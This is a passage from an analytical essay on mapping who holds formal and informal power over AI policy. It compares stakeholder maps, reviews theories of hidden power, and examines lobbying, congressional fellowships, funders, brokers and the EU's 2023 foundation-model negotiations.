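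Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did not set out to draw a map, but their list of actors can serve as one. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. For each risk they knew about, they rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to it and how responsible they were for dealing with it:

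- developers of general-purpose AI;
- developers of specialised AI;
- deployers, the organisations that put AI to use;
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data;
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies;
- users;
- affected stakeholders, such as employees subject to decisions made with AI.

Affected stakeholders had a median score of 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. General-purpose developers and governance actors scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. The study therefore separates those whom AI may harm from those who ought to act. But a high responsibility score doesn't necessarily mean high influence, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. They acknowledge that they didn't ask separately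 who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal. An expert could give regulators a 5 for having the power to stop a harm, or just for having a duty to try.

The most abstract of the six is Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*. It has only four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and AI itself. A table describes how each might use five forms of power:

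- economic power, over money, labour and other resources;
- epistemic power, over data and information systems;
- narrative power, over opinion and the stories people believe;
- authoritative power, which rests on others accepting an actor's right to command;
- physical power, over force, movement and access to places.

Counting AI as an actor is unusual. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that something functions as an actor when others have to adjust to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Their example is a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it. They do not claim that such systems are conscious or have moral standing. On a map of who can change a rule, though, a separate entry for AI could mislead readers by crediting a system with influence that belongs to the company that controls it.

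### The maps compared

| Map | Territory | Unit | Main way of sorting | Source of entries | Relations shown | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping AI | US AI policy | People and organisations | Sector | Open proposals, reviewed by the team | Mentions of other entries in the notes | 2026, beta |
| The 2022 map | AI governance, mainly in Europe and the US | Activities, with typical actors | Activity and pathway | Makers' own experience | Order of activities | 2022 |
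| Pliauskaite | The EU AI Act | Bodies with duties under the Act | Legal role and level of government | Public information on the Act | Hierarchy, duties to report and cooperate | May 2024 |
| Casovan and Sentinella | AI governance in general | 15 types of actor | Function | Laws, frameworks, reports, expert advice | Groups with a shared function | February 2025 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks from AI | Seven types of actor | Role in building, supplying, governing or using AI | Existing classifications | None | June 2026 |
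| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Power in market democracies | Four broad actors | Form of power | Political and social theory | Ways each actor can check the others | February 2026 |

None of these six maps starts from a pending decision. Pliauskaite's is the most specific because it covers a single law, but it shows who applies the law rather than who could change it. An analyst working on the release rule could take names or categories from any of the six, but would still have to judge whether each actor matters to that rule.

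### Sector and function instead of resources and fields

*The Digital Gorilla* is the only map that sorts by something like resources. Its category of economic power includes capital and labour, epistemic power includes data, and authoritative power includes the authority of courts. A second table lists ways each actor can check the others. For example, enterprises can check the state through lobbying, political donations and ownership of infrastructure that governments rely on, while the state can check AI through bans and export controls. This table is closer to Emerson's view of power as a relation than a single score for each actor would be. But its entries are examples, and nobody has measured how much of any form of power an actor holds.

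Pliauskaite's map sorts bodies by legal role, so it records one resource, legal authority, in great detail. For example, it shows that the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own bodies for breaking the Act. It does not show how much money or technical knowledge each body has. Kutscher tried to add this information in her study of the Act.

The other four maps sort by sector, activity, function or role in the supply chain. Mapping AI also gives each entry an "influence type". One sample entry lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a decision-maker, a builder and a narrator. These labels give some indication of how he might exert influence, but not over whom or over which decision.

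Sector is probably popular because it is easy to code. An organisation's website usually shows its sector, which stays the same whichever rule is under discussion. But sector can be a poor guide to what an actor controls. Mapping AI gives Amazon as an example of a deployer or platform. Amazon also rents out computing power, trains its own models and has invested in Anthropic. Its cloud business might matter most for the release rule, because the testing laboratory could rent chips from it.

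No map places actors in policy fields. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy, including finance and national security, were to AI risks, but not who makes decisions in those sectors. The makers of the 2022 map said they left out five areas, including national security and trade, because they knew too little about them or found them too specific. Their description of trade included import and export controls, the kind of power the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic four years later.

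An analyst can't use a map with very broad categories to study a dispute between two public bodies if the map treats them as one actor. Saeri and colleagues group governments, regulators and standards bodies together, and *The Digital Gorilla* puts all of government into the State. Both maps therefore put the Commerce Department and the European Commission in the same category, even though the Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the Commission had to deal with its effects.

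Some narrower guides are more useful for finding resources. *US Federal Agencies*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, covers the regulatory authorities, budgets and programmes of US executive branch offices. It lists the Commerce Department first in its index, so it would have been a better starting point in June 2026 than any of the six maps. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduced an interactive map of companies, lobbyists and money in Washington. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

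### How the makers found their entries

Open proposals can bring in people a small team has never heard of, but they favour actors already known to the people likely to submit proposals. Mapping AI uses only public information and lets people ask for changes or removal at any time. These rules are sensible for a public database of named individuals, but they make the map unlikely to include the adviser in the release rule, who may never have said anything in public.

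Mapping AI's belief scores also give more weight to what actors submit about themselves than to what others submit about them. That seems reasonable for questions such as when someone expects human-level AI, but it is riskier for a company's stance on regulation, because the company may have reasons to sound more supportive than it is.

Mapping AI's description of its government category gives congressional offices, state legislatures and agencies as examples, but not governors or courts. Both may appear in the full map, but someone using this list to decide whom to propose might not have thought of Governor Abbott, who held up data centres in Texas, or a judge in a copyright case.

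Saeri and colleagues took more care with their sample. They recruited through a database of researchers and conference attendees, participants' recommendations, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two routes, 163 completed the survey. The final panel came from 37 countries, though 79% of its members were from Europe or North America.

This sampling affected the ratings but not the list of seven actor types, which Saeri and colleagues had taken from existing classifications. In their comments, some experts objected that the study groups suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power together as infrastructure providers, although the two have different responsibilities and vulnerabilities. Saeri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. The grouping also matters for the release rule, because a testing laboratory that needs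 chips can't get them from a company that sells data.

Casovan and Sentinella worked from laws, governance frameworks and reports by international organisations. They also spoke to organisations that already had well-developed AI governance programmes. Those organisations deal regularly with auditors, software suppliers, law firms and consultants, which may be why two of the 15 types of actor are vendors that help companies govern their AI. Journalists and courts have no type of their own. A company's compliance team would seldom deal with either, but both can change the rules the company has to follow.

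The 2022 map draws on work its makers and their colleagues did in places such as the EU, the United States, France and the OECD. The makers rated their own understanding of each activity as high or low. They rated it low for corporate compliance and for coalition-building inside companies, where outsiders see little.

### Omissions that readers and makers have pointed out

One reader of the 2022 map thought it underplayed the media and culture. The map covered companies' public relations teams, but not the news organisations those teams try to influence, which have agendas of their own. The reader's examples were Rupert Murdoch's political influence in several countries, investigative journalism, Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and the footballer Marcus Rashford's campaign for free school meals. The reader wasn't sure how much such people would matter for AI.

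One of the map's makers replied that they had not seen these actors significantly influence AI governance, so they did not feel able to explain how such influence would work. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used the data of millions of Facebook users, had changed some minds about AI, but only because lobbyists and advisers kept raising it with policymakers.

The map leaves out reporters for two reasons. It links activities that lead step by step to a change in how developers behave, and a newspaper story has no fixed place in that sequence. Its makers also knew policy work from the inside, where the lobbyist who mentions a scandal is easier to see than the reporter who uncovered it. A map of resources would probably include the reporter, because if lobbyists need a scandal to make their case, whoever can publish it or hold it back controls something they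 depend on.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues classify media as an environment and culture as a context, not as actors, because neither is an organised body whose decisions others can identify. That is fair for "the media" as a whole, but a particular newspaper has an owner and an editor and decides what to print. Universities, charities and international bodies don't get their own entries either. The paper assigns each to one of the main actors according to who funds it and whom it answers to, so a state-funded laboratory may count as part of the State. This would hide a disagreement between the laboratory that tests a model and the ministry that pays for the tests.

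Of the six maps, only Mapping AI has a category for the media. Musicians and other artists might fit under labour and civil society, which includes creative guilds. Some cultural organisations are trying to influence policy. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, close to what Nvidia paid, and that a society representing composers and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. These payments suggest that an analyst should check for cultural actors, at least when a rule touches copyright. They do not show that either group got what it wanted, and some of the money may have been spent on issues other than AI.

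The IAPP acknowledges that its 2025 map leaves out the venues where actors meet, such as conferences, summits and workshops. It says these events have led to significant changes in policy but gives no examples, and the conference it mentions by name is its own. Still, the claim is plausible, since an official may hear an idea at a workshop long before it reaches a consultation.

These venues are missing because the map shows types of actor, and a conference is not an actor. The map does include professional associations, which organise conferences, but listing an organiser doesn't show who met whom. Showing that would require links between people who attended the same events, and the map contains only 15 general types of actor.

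New kinds of actor can also appear after a map's makers have chosen its categories. When the *Interactive AI Governance Map*, another online map, came out, a reader commented that it might soon need a section for grassroots campaigns such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. The map takes suggestions through a spreadsheet, which makes it easy to add an organisation to an existing category, but someone still has to notice when the categories need to change.

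### When a map can leave informal influence out

A map of legal duties does not need to list informal influence. A company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in Europe has to know who can certify the system, who can investigate it and who receives reports of serious incidents. Pliauskaite's map gives this information, and readers can check every duty against the Act. Adding an adviser whom a commissioner trusts would not help the company comply, and few readers could verify that adviser's influence.

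The same defence works for *The Digital Gorilla*, which is meant to show how the balance of power shifts across a whole society and does not need to name individuals. It is less convincing for Mapping AI, which aims to cover "individuals and groups with the potential to shape AI policy". By that standard, leaving out an influential adviser is a real gap, even if the rule about public information makes it hard to avoid.

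A map of duties is a poor guide to who has influence. Pliauskaite's title calls the bodies "stakeholders", which could encourage readers to use the map that way, although no AI developer has an entry. The map correctly shows that the AI Office helps to draw up codes of practice. It does not show the independent experts who later chaired the drafting of the code for general-purpose AI, because the process had not begun in May 2024. A campaigner who wanted to change the code's wording would have needed their names, though a compliance officer could manage without them.

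## How informal power works and why maps miss it

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether and how informal power can be studied. Access is easy to confuse with influence. A person has access if they can make their case to someone who takes part in a decision, and influence if they change the outcome. Most public evidence about informal power in AI policy, such as lists of meetings, is evidence of access.

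### The argument over hidden power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by reconstructing decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations and recording whose proposals succeeded. He found that mostly different people were influential in each area, with the mayor as the main exception. Other researchers could check his evidence, but the method only works if there was a decision to study.

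Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz attacked this starting point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that a group can also use its power to keep an issue from coming up. They describe a professor who resolves to criticise an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits in silence, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. The minutes would show no disagreement. Similarly, a committee chair might never schedule a hearing on the release rule, and a map built from hearings and votes would leave out whoever had persuaded the chair.

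Steven Lukes went further in *Power* (1974). He argued that people may have no grievance to suppress because someone has shaped what they want or think is possible. If legislators came to believe that only developers could judge whether a model was safe, they might never want outside tests, and nobody would have to block a bill requiring them.

Dahl had already raised the main difficulty in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to rule it, a believer in a ruling elite can always suppose that a hidden group stands behind them, and another group behind that, so no evidence could refute the theory. Nelson Polsby added in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) that an analyst who assigns people "real" interests can call them deluded whenever they disagree with the analyst.

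Bachrach and Baratz's claim is easier to test than Lukes's. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), they accepted that if an analyst finds no grievance, open or hidden, the analyst should presume that people agree. An interviewer could therefore test their claim by asking the professor why he kept quiet. Lukes has to say what people would have wanted if nobody had shaped their views. He suggested watching what they do when those in power have less control over them, but such moments are rare.

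Matthew Crenson showed in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) that comparing similar places can help reveal informal power. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power kept people from raising the issue for years, although the company did very little. The comparison is suggestive, but a town with one main employer also has its own reasons to be careful about regulating it.

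The pluralists' demand for evidence seems right for adding names to a map. An analyst who names someone should be able to say what that person did and what would count against the claim, even though some hidden power probably leaves no evidence.

### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of these channels in AI policy. It examines regulatory capture, which the paper defines as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei interviewed experts for 40 to 60 minutes each. He found them through lists of AI policy experts, employers, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different politics and backgrounds.

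The 17 interviews were with two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of mechanisms, asked them to add any that were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

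| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from prestige or a reputation for expertise | 7 |
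| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events, influence journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Pay for campaigns, offer speaking engagements | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall a committee or agency | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with comments | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The other five channels each came up in three to six interviews. They were the revolving door between government and industry, relationship networks, shared group identity, influence over private regulators such as auditors, and public relations.

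The numbers reflect perceptions. Fifteen experts thought agenda-setting was important, but that does not show that it changed any rules. Showing people a list also affects what they mention, and channels that work in private, perhaps including threats, may score low because few outsiders see them. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

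The interviewees' examples of agenda-setting were fairly visible, so its high score may not support Bachrach and Baratz, whom Wei and colleagues cite. Companies told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race, or held workshops on which harms deserved attention. Some experts thought that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for later laws. California's SB 53 then required published safety frameworks, which several developers already had. This fits the experts' view, although legislators might have copied the practice because it seemed sensible.

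Later evidence suggests that the score for donations is out of date, and experts asked today would probably mention them more often. By February 2026, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others had put $50 million into Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta had announced $65 million for state contests, and the rival group Public First hoped to raise $50 million.

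### How decision makers describe their own power

Wei's interviewees mostly described other people's behaviour. By contrast, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, sent personalised questionnaires to 12 decision makers in North America and Europe. Respondents included a senator, a public servant who worked on AI policy, the scientific director of a research institute and a rabbi. The questions covered 13 "levers of power", including regulators, professional norms, informal governing bodies and personal contacts.

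The senator said he asks lobbyists who disagrees with them and why, and discounts their view if he later finds a major objection they left out. If so, lobbyists who want to keep their access have a reason to mention the other side. The director of a think tank recalled doubting whether to address a United Nations committee until their mother-in-law insisted. A stakeholder map would probably leave out the mother-in-law, though she may have decided whether the director spoke.

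Almost everyone who answered the question said stakeholders could contact them. Mackenzie and colleagues doubted this, because institutional barriers keep the general public from reaching most respondents. The public servant also said yes, but asked for strict anonymity. People's accounts of their own accessibility are therefore weak evidence of who can reach them.

Two of the study's five closing hypotheses are that informal methods are gaining leverage as formal ones fall behind, and that informal influence remains elitist and siloed. Neither has much support yet. The status of informal governing bodies is rated "inconclusive" in the study's table, and the study does not explain the analysis behind its ratings. Twelve people's accounts of their own power can suggest what to look for, but can't show how common it is.

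### Personal access to a leader

A company with access to a leader can explain what it wants, hear what worries the government and sometimes get a problem to the top of a busy official's list. The clearest recent record for a frontier developer comes from Germany. In May 2026, the government answered questions from Green members of parliament about its contacts with eleven technology companies since it took office a year earlier. The answer, published as the Bundestag's *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026), lists five meetings with OpenAI's chief executive in 2025:

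| Date | Government member | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Karsten Wildberger, digital minister | General exchange |
| 24 September | Friedrich Merz, chancellor | Conversation at the company's request |
| 25 September | Karsten Wildberger | Digital policy |
| 25 September | Lars Klingbeil, finance minister | General exchange |
| 22 October | Karsten Wildberger | Digital policy, follow-up |

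The government withheld the names of company representatives to protect their privacy, so the list gives only their job titles. osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns* names Altman and quotes Rebecca Lenhard, one of the Greens who asked the questions. She said meeting him could be useful, but that the government had to explain why other chief executives did not seem to have comparable access.

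Counting only chief executives' meetings misses other contact between companies and government. Altman had unusual access for one person, but Google appears in 16 entries in the government's annex of contacts, compared with eight for OpenAI. On 6 May 2026, Microsoft's president of global affairs met senior officials from the foreign, interior, defence and economics ministries.

None of this shows what he achieved. The government says it keeps no minutes of such conversations and has no duty to record every call or email, so the list may be incomplete. On the day Altman met Merz, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a plan to supply AI to public administration, and Wildberger welcomed it. The companies must have prepared the plan before the meeting. The June meeting could have helped, or the government might have supported the project without it.

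A resource table would list OpenAI's models, money and engineers, but not an hour-long meeting with the chancellor. A political leader can withdraw such access at any time, and it may belong to the executive rather than the company. An economist told Wei and colleagues that one AI executive's many relationships and outgoing manner helped give the company a greater voice. If that executive resigned, a map of the company's other resources would show no change.

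### People who move between companies and government

Former officials know how their old office works and whom to call. Officials may also influence policy before they leave, if they avoid upsetting a possible employer. One of Wei's interviewees expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in great demand. Other interviewees did not yet see the revolving door as a major problem.

The effect of hiring former officials is hard to judge. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, private meetings between senators, executives and researchers in 2023. The aide may have helped, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor and one of the largest companies in the industry, so it might have had two seats anyway. In Europe,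 the best-known case is Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied over the AI Act.

Moves between jobs usually leave a clear trace in press releases, online CVs and lobbying registers. American lobbyists have to list the senior government posts they held in the previous 20 years, although policy executives who don't lobby enough to register do not. Maps often lose this information because they list each person under one employer on one date. A former aide to the majority leader who now works at Microsoft, for example, appears only under Microsoft.

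### Unpaid and part-time advisers

Governments also bring in outsiders who keep their other jobs. In the United States, they can serve as special government employees, a legal category that allows up to 130 days of work in a year, with or without pay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI in this role. In Britain, Matt Clifford, who co-founded an investment firm for start-ups, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In January 2025 the government said it would take forward all 50 of the plan's recommendations.

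Ministers who wanted economic growth from AI chose Clifford, an investor, to write a plan for it, so some of the fifty accepted recommendations would probably have appeared whoever wrote them. Their acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of his influence than it seems. A better test would compare the plan with what officials were already proposing, and look for ideas that came from Clifford and survived opposition.

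An adviser with a public title leaves at least an announcement and perhaps an ethics waiver, though many special government employees file financial disclosures that the public can't see. Friends who advise a minister by text message may leave no public record, like the adviser missing from the worked example of Coleman's model. Maps that sort people into government or industry have no good place for someone who belongs to both. If an analyst puts an investor under "venture capital", readers won't see that the investor also worked in government.

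### Drafting and technical advice

Whoever writes the first draft of a rule decides which options others argue about. A European policy executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a formal proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have more data than their opponents.

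People outside industry also draft policy. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* published details of the email in October 2023. RAND replied that Alstott had wanted to keep the plan private because it was unfinished.

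Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a licensing scheme. Alstott may have influenced it, but Altman had also urged Congress to license developers, and the idea was widely discussed. Without drafts or testimony from the senators' staff, there is no way to tell whose version they used, if either. Congress did not pass the scheme, so any influence Alstott had on it did not change the law.

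Drafting usually leaves traces in emails, file histories and passages that match an outside document. Most of these stay private, and the finished bill bears the names of the senators who introduced it. A resource map would correctly record the senators' authority to introduce the bill, but it might omit the person who chose the wording.

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

The same Politico article started a larger argument about who pays the people who give such advice. It reported that Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such placements.

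Fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Schumer with AI legislation. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also feared that licensing would entrench the leading developers. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

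The funders rejected this account. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, and that the OpenAI grant funded safety research and was not an investment. He argued that rules for frontier models would cost the large companies most and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

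An Open Philanthropy web document from August 2022 complicates the reply about screening. It said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This suggests that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, but does not show that it rejected everyone else.

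Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's story for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly" using its influence. That seems too strong, because part of Politico's evidence came from Horizon's own website, which listed fellows and where they worked. But the public could not see how much the fellows contributed to a bill. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with licensing. These offices had a reason to play down an outsider's role.

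A later report also documents placements without showing influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the Act. The case shows only that a fellow was in the office, which does not establish the headline's claim that Horizon "secured influence".

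Other groups place fellows in the same way. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them, Victoria Houed, hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the Speaker's office, where she helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She told Roll Call that rank and committee membership matter more in Congress than good ideas. Technology companies also fund congressional staff, according to another 2023 Politico report.

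People even disagree about which way such staff push policy. Horizon's critics feared that its fellows would promote licensing. A former staffer interviewed by Wei thought that more technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. Both could be right about different fellows. Critics and supporters agreed that Congress has too few technical staff of its own, which is why an office would accept a free expert.

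### Funders behind organisations

Unlike a fellow, who works in one office, a funder can support many organisations at once. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. It had also given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. A map that lists RAND and CSET separately is accurate, but readers may assume the two are unconnected sources of advice. If both recommend a rule, their shared funder makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence of broad support than it appears.

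Both organisations said that their funders do not control their conclusions. Even if that is true, the funders may still have influence. One of Wei's interviewees said of industry money that a company can support people who already agree with it instead of paying anyone to change their mind. The researcher stays honest, but can now hire assistants and spend more time in Washington. If foundation money works the same way, looking for pressure on individual researchers would miss most of its effect.

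Wei was a fellow at RAND when he studied industry influence, and gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work. This does not undermine his counts, but it makes the study's exclusive focus on companies worth noting. The study acknowledges that other special interests can influence policy too.

Grants are often easy to find in funders' databases and tax filings, but they are harder to trace when they pass through intermediaries. The Washington Examiner reports that Horizon received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation manages money for many wealthy donors, so the records may name it but not the original donor.

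Knowing who gave money does not show what effect it had. In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Washington Examiner notes that The Argument, a news outlet, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later ran articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. Many outlets without such a grant publish similar articles, so the timing is weak evidence that the money influenced The Argument's coverage.

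### Brokers

Brokers influence policy by introducing people, vouching for them and passing information between groups that rarely talk. The sociologist Ronald Burt called the gaps between such groups "structural holes". A broker can decide what crosses the gap, and so may have a lot of influence without much money or any authority.

Jason Matheny is a plausible example of informal power. He founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, ran RAND and joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. According to the Washington Examiner, he told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. His statement is better evidence of influence than his list of jobs, but heads of think tanks have good reason to claim credit. The government could also have used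 RAND's work to justify what it had already decided.

Matheny's list of posts shows that he could have connected these groups. To show that he acted as a broker, an analyst would need to know whom he introduced, or what a White House official learned through him and would not have heard otherwise. Calendars, emails and interviews might provide this evidence. Maps usually record people and organisations one at a time, so Matheny would appear under RAND with no link to the other groups.

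Connections do not always give a broker power. Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould tested this in *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994), using Laumann and Knoke's data on American health policy. They found that government bodies that linked otherwise separate groups gained influence only if they avoided taking sides in public. If AI policy works similarly, the most influential broker over the release rule could be an official who has never publicly said what the rule should contain. A map that codes people by their public positions would record little about that official.

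### Deference to an expected reaction

An actor can have influence without doing anything, because others adjust to what they think it would do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937. Wei and colleagues include, among their examples of private threats, a regulator that declines to investigate a company because it expects the company to sue. The company need not make a threat, or even know that anyone considered an investigation.

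A public announcement can also shape what officials expect. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Campaign records would show any donations the firm made, but not whether a legislator had dropped an idea after reading the announcement.

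Leading the Future could have a similar effect on the release rule. A legislator who feared its advertisements might remove the testing requirement before showing the bill to anyone. A resource map would include the group's money, and the field entries might include elections, but the analyst would see only a bill without a testing requirement. The legislator might also have removed it because the tests were too expensive or no laboratory could run them. An earlier draft would show that the bill once included the requirement, but learning why the legislator removed it would probably take an interview with the legislator or an aide, who may not want to admit that fear was the reason.

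## Three regulatory episodes compared with the map

One way to test a map of resources and policy fields is to see how well it would have worked on disputes whose course is now known. Three useful cases are the EU's 2023 argument over foundation models, the attempt since 2025 to stop US states from regulating AI, and the 2026 call to slow frontier development.

Nobody is known to have published such a map before these disputes, so an analyst has to reconstruct one from what was public at the time. For each dispute, the analyst lists the actors the map would have named, sets out what happened, and looks for people who changed the decision but were missing from the list or too low on it. The analyst also has to consider whether formal powers and public positions already explain the outcome, in which case a missing name may not matter much. Hindsight is a problem throughout, because the right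 actors are easier to think of once the outcome is known.

### The EU's rules for foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. At the start of November 2023, the Act was in the last stage of negotiation. The European Parliament wanted strict rules for all foundation models, while Spain, then chairing the Council of member states, preferred a graduated approach.

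A map drawn at that point would have started with the actors who held legal authority or votes: the Parliament's negotiators, the Commission, the Spanish presidency and the largest member states. France, Germany and Italy together had about 47% of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments, so they needed an ally.

Among companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have ranked first. They were far ahead of their European rivals in computing resources, funding, data and talent, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany would have ranked well below them. Mistral was only a few months old and had released its first model in September.

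Events then moved quickly:

- In early November, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models at a technical meeting in the Council. Taylor Wessing reports that the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.
- On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in the words quoted by Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and Euractiv (2023) reported that it wanted no sanctions at first.
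- On 21 November, members of the Parliament met Commission and Council officials to discuss a softer proposal, which TIME described as a setback for the Parliament.
- On 27 November, another technical meeting ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.
- On 8 December, the negotiators reached a deal.

The three governments did not win their main demand, because the deal put legal duties on all providers of general-purpose models. But they got part of what they wanted, including a code of practice and a delay in fines for these providers until August 2026, a year after the duties began. Mistral, which was known for open models, could also benefit from the Act's exceptions for them, and its models were then far below the threshold for the heavier duties. The weighted average in the EU tests would have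 predicted roughly this kind of compromise.

#### Mistral and Cédric O

The map would have been right about the governments but probably wrong about the two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' sudden change of position to pressure from national AI companies, and TIME reports that both start-ups had argued against regulating foundation models. Their small stock of chips and money didn't reflect how much two large governments wanted them to succeed. Fortune (2023) called the German government an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, which had funding from the industrial companies SAP and Bosch.

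Fortune also reported that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, was leading the company's lobbying. O had been France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. A map that listed organisations would have shown Mistral as a small company, if at all. O was hardly hidden, though, because an analyst could easily have found him by looking up the company's founders.

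It is much harder to show that he changed anything. The press accounts show that he lobbied and had good access, but not what French officials had planned to do before they heard from him. Fortune said only that his role couldn't hurt Mistral.

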